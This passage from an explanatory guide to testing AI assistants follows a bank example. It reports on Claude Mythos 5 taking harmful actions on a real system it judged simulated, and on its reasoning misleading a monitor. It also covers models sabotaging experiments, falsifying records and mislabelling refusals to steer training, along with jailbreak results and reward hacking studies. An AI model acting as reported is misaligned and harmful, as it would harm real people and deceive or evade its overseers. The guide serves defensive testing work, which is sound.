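During the incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and it clearly identified only about 1% of tool results as coming from real systems. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result on its own, they judged that 79% came from real systems. Anthropic then edited the transcript at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, to give stronger evidence that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about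 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, as before. It abandoned its original route to publishing the package only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet.

Claude Mythos 5 treated a real system as a test and used that to justify causing harm. Testers who rely on the prompt to tell a model whether it is in a test environment have no protection if the prompt is wrong, so they need to check the isolation themselves. For example, a bank could try to send an email and a one-penny payment from inside its test environment to accounts it controls. If either arrives, the environment is not isolated.

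The incidents also revealed a gap in Anthropic's tests before release, which had not found misconduct this serious. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When Anthropic built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic doesn't treat these figures as estimates for real use, since the test used an auditing model to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often such conditions arise. The two newer models also took these actions only after their output had correctly described the situation as simulated.

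The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a separate incident in its own tests, for which it had deliberately switched on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted, and concludes that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation. The model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even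 if the model reasons that the situation is simulated. This seems right, because Claude Mythos 5 gave the same justification when the situation was real.

In one of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of which systems the task covered stopped Claude Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. The bank should therefore test whether its assistant still follows the system prompt late in a conversation, after it has made several related tool calls.

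### Misconduct in invented workplaces

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for serious misconduct by AI agents in simulated jobs. They wrote scenarios, ran them with the auditing agent Petri and read the transcripts. They then ran three of the scenarios 20 times with each of 12 or 13 models.

In one scenario, a research agent objected to an experiment at an AI company. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one, while the other ten models took no covert action. In another, the founder of a failing company asked an agent to help hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 falsified company records in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. In the third, an agent learned that its employer was publishing a misleading safety result. No model leaked confidential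 information directly in more than 3 of 20 runs, but in one transcript Claude Opus 4.5 gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her word a public question.

These scenarios do not represent ordinary use, and Lynch and colleagues don't present them as if they did. The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the details to suit particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they had not found the version that would tempt that model. Even 0 failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 14% in the same scenario. To estimate how often such misconduct happens in real use, a developer would also need to know how often similar situations arise:

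rate in use = share of conversations with such a situation × rate of misconduct in that situation

If one bank conversation in 50,000 resembled the fraud scenario, even a model that always falsified records in that scenario would do so in only 0.002% of conversations. The case studies estimate how often a model fails in one version of each scenario, and a sample of real conversations would help to estimate how often similar situations arise. The case studies are most useful for showing that a failure is possible and worth looking for.

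In the fourth case study, Claude models judged transcripts in which another model had refused an order on moral grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the prompt said that the "compliant" label would be used for this instead, it was wrong 3.3% of the time. Models from other developers were much less affected, but all the transcripts showed a Claude model refusing for reasons that Claude judges may be especially inclined to defend. Stricter labelling rules reduced the errors, though some judges then often declined to give a label. The bank should therefore avoid telling its judge how the labels will be used.

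### What to monitor after release

After release, the bank can check its forecast by scoring a random sample of real conversations with the same judge. In a sample of 100,000 ordinary conversations, the forecast of 0.02% implies 20 leaks. Suppose the judge flags 40, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. The bank then replays the same conversations in its simulation with the released assistant and finds 22 leaks. This is close to the forecast, so the conversation mix has changed little, and the bank should look for a difference between the simulated conditions and the live product, such as a new paragraph in the system prompt.

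The sample has to be random. If the bank reviewed only complaints and flagged conversations, it would find more leaks per conversation but could not compare the rate with its forecast. It should keep those cases as a separate source of new failures. Other records can correct other parts of the estimate:

| What to record | What it helps to correct |
|---|---|
| Share of conversations by language, task and file type | The weights given to each kind of request |
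| Suspected attacks, including failed ones | The hostile share and the mix of attack methods |
| Every customer record the assistant opens, and for whom | Leaks that the judge missed |
| Conversation length and the turn on which a leak occurred | The assumption that a single reply is enough |
| Changes to the system prompt, tools and filters | The match between simulation and product |
| Complaints and unexplained behaviour | The list of failures to look for |

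The third row is especially useful because the bank's database can log each access without relying on a language model's judgement. The assistant may need to open another customer's record to check a payment, so doing so is not always a violation, but the bank can use the log to choose which conversations to read.

The assistant's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Claude Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning described everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But with the internal research model, the same monitor raised an alarm only when it could read the reasoning, because the model had acknowledged the harm there. The bank should therefore run its monitor both with and without the reasoning.

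Finally, the bank needs to keep its records and search them more than once. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents but missed the set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. When the bank learns of a new kind of leak, it can search its old conversations for earlier examples and use them to correct its estimate and its list of things to test.

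## Retesting after fixes, further training and new versions

When a tester finds a leak, training the assistant on that conversation until the leak stops often fixes only that wording and leaves the underlying weakness in place. It is safer to reproduce the leak, identify the class of input that triggers it, fix the assistant's behaviour across that class, and then test on examples from the class that the engineers kept out of the fix.

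### From one leak to a class

Suppose one of the bank's fraud investigators gets another customer's balance by quoting an account number without a name. The engineers rerun the conversation 20 times in fresh sessions, then change one feature at a time (all figures in this example are illustrative):

| Change to the conversation | Leaks in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| New wording, same request | 13 |
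| Phone number in place of the account number | 12 |
| Asks for an address, not a balance | 15 |
| Adds the other customer's name | 0 |

The leak stops only when the name is added, so the class is probably requests that identify another customer by something other than a name. This kind of work needs clear violations. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing jailbreak failures, leaves out vague or merely suggestive answers because they make it hard to tell whether a repair has removed the behaviour.

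The engineers then train two copies of the assistant. They train the first only on the original conversation, paired with a refusal. They train the second on varied requests that use account numbers and phone numbers, along with legitimate requests that also use them. Neither training set includes requests that identify a customer by payment reference or postal address.

| Test | Before | Trained on one wording | Trained on the class |
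|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks in the original conversation | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Leaks with new wordings and account or phone numbers | 65% | 55% | 2% |
| Leaks with payment references or postal addresses | 60% | 58% | 9% |
| Refusals of questions about the customer's own payments | 1% | 1% | 6% |

Both copies pass a replay of the original attack, but the copy trained on one wording still leaks in more than half of the other tests. Training on the class worked much better, though a 9% leak rate is still too high and the assistant now refuses more legitimate questions. If the engineers use the payment references to improve the fix, they will need another kind of identifier for the final check.

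Software repair has a similar problem. *P2Patch* (2026) describes an automated system that patches security flaws and then looks for ways around its own patches. In 41% of runs, the system produced a patch that blocked the original exploit but later failed against another exploit of the same flaw. The researchers confirmed every bypass by running it, but they did not automatically check whether each one differed in substance from the original exploit, so some may be close variants.

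The bank may also be able to fix this class of failure outside the model. If the database returned only the records the logged-in customer may see, the assistant would have no other customer's balance to reveal. This protects customers more reliably than training does, but the assistant sometimes needs to check a payee's details, and the restriction would not make the model better at keeping the rule. The engineers should therefore test the model both with and without the database restriction.

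### What a test result applies to

A test result applies to one version of the model, with one system prompt, one set of tools and one set of safeguards. If any of these changes, the result may no longer hold:

| Change | Why the old result may not hold |
|---|---|
| Any further training, including an update by the vendor | It can alter behaviour on subjects that the training never mentioned |
| New system prompt | It can introduce an aim that conflicts with the rule |
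| New tool or file type | It gives the assistant another way to leak and attackers another way in |
| Longer conversations or more reasoning | The tests covered only shorter ones |
| Weaker filter or message limit | The result may have depended on it |
| New group of customers | They send a different mix of requests |
| Newly published attack | The assistant is the same, but the old tests left this attack out |

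The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, gives similar grounds for reassessing a model, including further training, additional tools, more computing power when the model runs, new uses, and incidents involving similar models. The bank should ask its vendor for a version of the model that stays unchanged, so that no update takes effect before the bank has tested it.

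### New versions can be weaker

Developers might expect each new version to keep the protections of the last and add more. Mitra's study of four generations of Google's Gemma models suggests that this doesn't always happen. An evolutionary search attacked each generation three times from different random seeds. The table gives the average share of attacks that produced harmful content, using the stricter scoring of the November 2026 revision, along with the results for 400 harmful requests that the search had not altered:

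| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks evolved against that model | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Unaltered requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

All three searches on Gemma 3 succeeded more often than any search on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. With only three seeds per model, the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.10, so the difference can't be statistically significant, and Mitra presents the pattern only as directional. Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images, and Mitra suspects that the change in architecture disrupted its safety training. Different training data, a different training method or greater ability could also explain the result.

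The search had selected attacks that worked on Gemma 2, so they were likely to do worse on any other model. A developer who replayed them on Gemma 3 would have seen their success rate fall from 19.0% to under 7% and might have wrongly concluded that Gemma 3 was much safer.

Mitra argues that static benchmarks would miss the rise and fall entirely. However, the study's unaltered requests succeeded about twice as often on Gemma 3 as on Gemma 2, which is evidence against this claim, though Mitra ran them only once per model. A fixed set of prompts can reveal a regression if the prompts weren't chosen because they worked on the old version.

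The overall rate can also hide a weakness in one category. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the success rate for cybercrime fell from 83% to 2%, but the rate for misinformation was still 53%.

Old attacks are worth replaying on new versions because they sometimes still work. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the research organisation FAR.AI. The model refused every direct harmful request, but an unmodified public jailbreak written for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, succeeded 100% of the time. The attack took about 15 minutes of work, so DeepSeek could have found the problem with little effort before release. Because DeepSeek published the model's weights, it can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

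Other models did far better in FAR.AI's later tests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. The cost varied more than a hundredfold across them, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. A developer could track this cost from one version to the next, much as Redwood Research tracked the time its contractors needed to find a failure.

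### Later training can undo a constraint

A constraint can also weaken when a developer trains the same model further. In *GRP-Obliteration* (2026), researchers at Microsoft used reinforcement learning to train 15 open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, each on a single, fairly mild harmful request, giving higher scores for fuller compliance. This weakened refusals in categories the training had not covered. GPT-OSS 20B became more vulnerable in every category of a broad safety benchmark.

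The result shows that retesting only the subject of the new training isn't enough. But the training deliberately rewarded harmful compliance, so ordinary fine-tuning, on complaint letters for example, may not have the same effect. Microsoft also warns that safety can deteriorate without loss of usefulness, and advises teams to run safety evaluations alongside capability tests whenever they adapt a model.

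A model can pass tests of its apparent beliefs and still respond badly to later training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this sometimes misbehave in unrelated situations too. In earlier research, telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable prevented this spread. Jose and Stastny tried to instil the same idea beforehand by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find flaws.

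The documents seemed to work, as the model described reward hacking favourably, applied the idea in related contexts and defended it in debate. The researchers then trained it on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, where it learned to cheat almost every time. Its misalignment scores, where higher is worse, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. The implanted belief therefore did not prevent the misbehaviour and may have made it worse, whereas an instruction in the training prompt did prevent it.

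The evidence comes from one model and one set of tasks, and the documents had already increased misbehaviour on one test before the model learned to cheat. In another experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with a particular ethical outlook, and the model adopted that outlook once it had learned to cheat. They think it is easier to create a new association this way than to override one from pretraining. However, the benefits of Kutasov and colleagues' documents did last through later reinforcement learning, so the effects of further training are hard to predict. An assistant that explains the privacy rule perfectly may stop following it after the bank has rewarded it for settling complaints faster, so the bank should run its final tests after the last stage of training.

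### A retest schedule

The bank can match the amount of testing to the size of the change:

| When | What to run |
|---|---|
| After every change | All past leaks, a fixed set of test prompts, and legitimate requests that resemble attacks |
| After any training, or a new tool or file type | The same, plus held-out members of each class the bank has fixed, and a fresh adaptive campaign |
| Every six months, even without changes | A fresh adaptive campaign with different testers, and a new held-out set |

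Replays are cheap to automate, but each needs several runs, because an attack that still works can fail by chance.

In the fresh campaign, some testers should adapt the old attacks, while others start without seeing them. The adapted attacks show whether the bank fixed a whole class of attacks or only one wording. Testers who haven't seen the old attacks are more likely to find weaknesses that the update introduced.

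Because a held-out set loses value with use, the bank should move old sets into the replay tests and write new ones. To keep the scores comparable, it should also run each new set on the old version of the assistant. If the old version leaked on 3% of the old set, and both versions leak on 5% of the new set, the increase reflects a harder set, not a regression (these figures are again illustrative).

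### The release decision

The bank should set its limits before it sees the results, for the same reason that it wrote down the rule before testing. It then has four main options:

| Decision | What would justify it |
|---|---|
| Proceed | The upper bound on the leak rate is below the limit, the tests caught the positive control, and a fresh campaign found no serious leak |
| Restrict | The serious leaks all depend on a feature, language or group of users that the bank can exclude |
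| Add safeguards | A separate check can stop the leaks, and it withstands testers who know how it works |
| Retrain | Leaks occur in several unrelated classes or in ordinary conversations, so no restriction or safeguard would contain them |

In the bank's cross-validation, instructions hidden in uploaded files caused far more leaks than any other attack. If the finished assistant has the same weakness, the bank could release it without file uploads. Testers would first have to check that customers can't cause the same leaks by pasting a file's text into the chat.

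A safeguard that relies on another model needs especially rigorous testing, because Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat most of the filters they tested. A permission check in the database is easier to trust. Retraining can remove the cause of the leaks, but it also invalidates the earlier results and uses up some of the held-out material. The bank therefore has to allow time for another full round of tests.

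The decision also depends on whether the bank can reverse it. A bank that hosts its own assistant can switch it off within minutes, so it could start with a few thousand customers and expand if monitoring finds no problems. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, so it needs stronger evidence before release.

### What the rules require

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its large-scale risks acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary, add protections and assess it again. Their evaluations must test safeguards under attack, including jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning. If a deliberate change to a model undermines the case for its safety, they must complete a new assessment before releasing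 the change. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

The Act itself is binding. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

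The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year from 2028. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, and they must review their safeguards when deciding whether to deploy it. Each developer explains in its own safety framework when a modification counts as substantial. The audits check whether companies comply with their own standards, as NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, so a developer with undemanding standards could pass.

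Both sets of rules concern large-scale dangers such as weapons and major cyberattacks. They apply to the companies that develop the most powerful models, so they would probably cover the bank's vendor and not the bank. Ordinary data-protection law covers a leaked account balance. The bank can learn from the vendor's reports when the underlying model has changed, but not whether its own assistant still keeps customers' data private.
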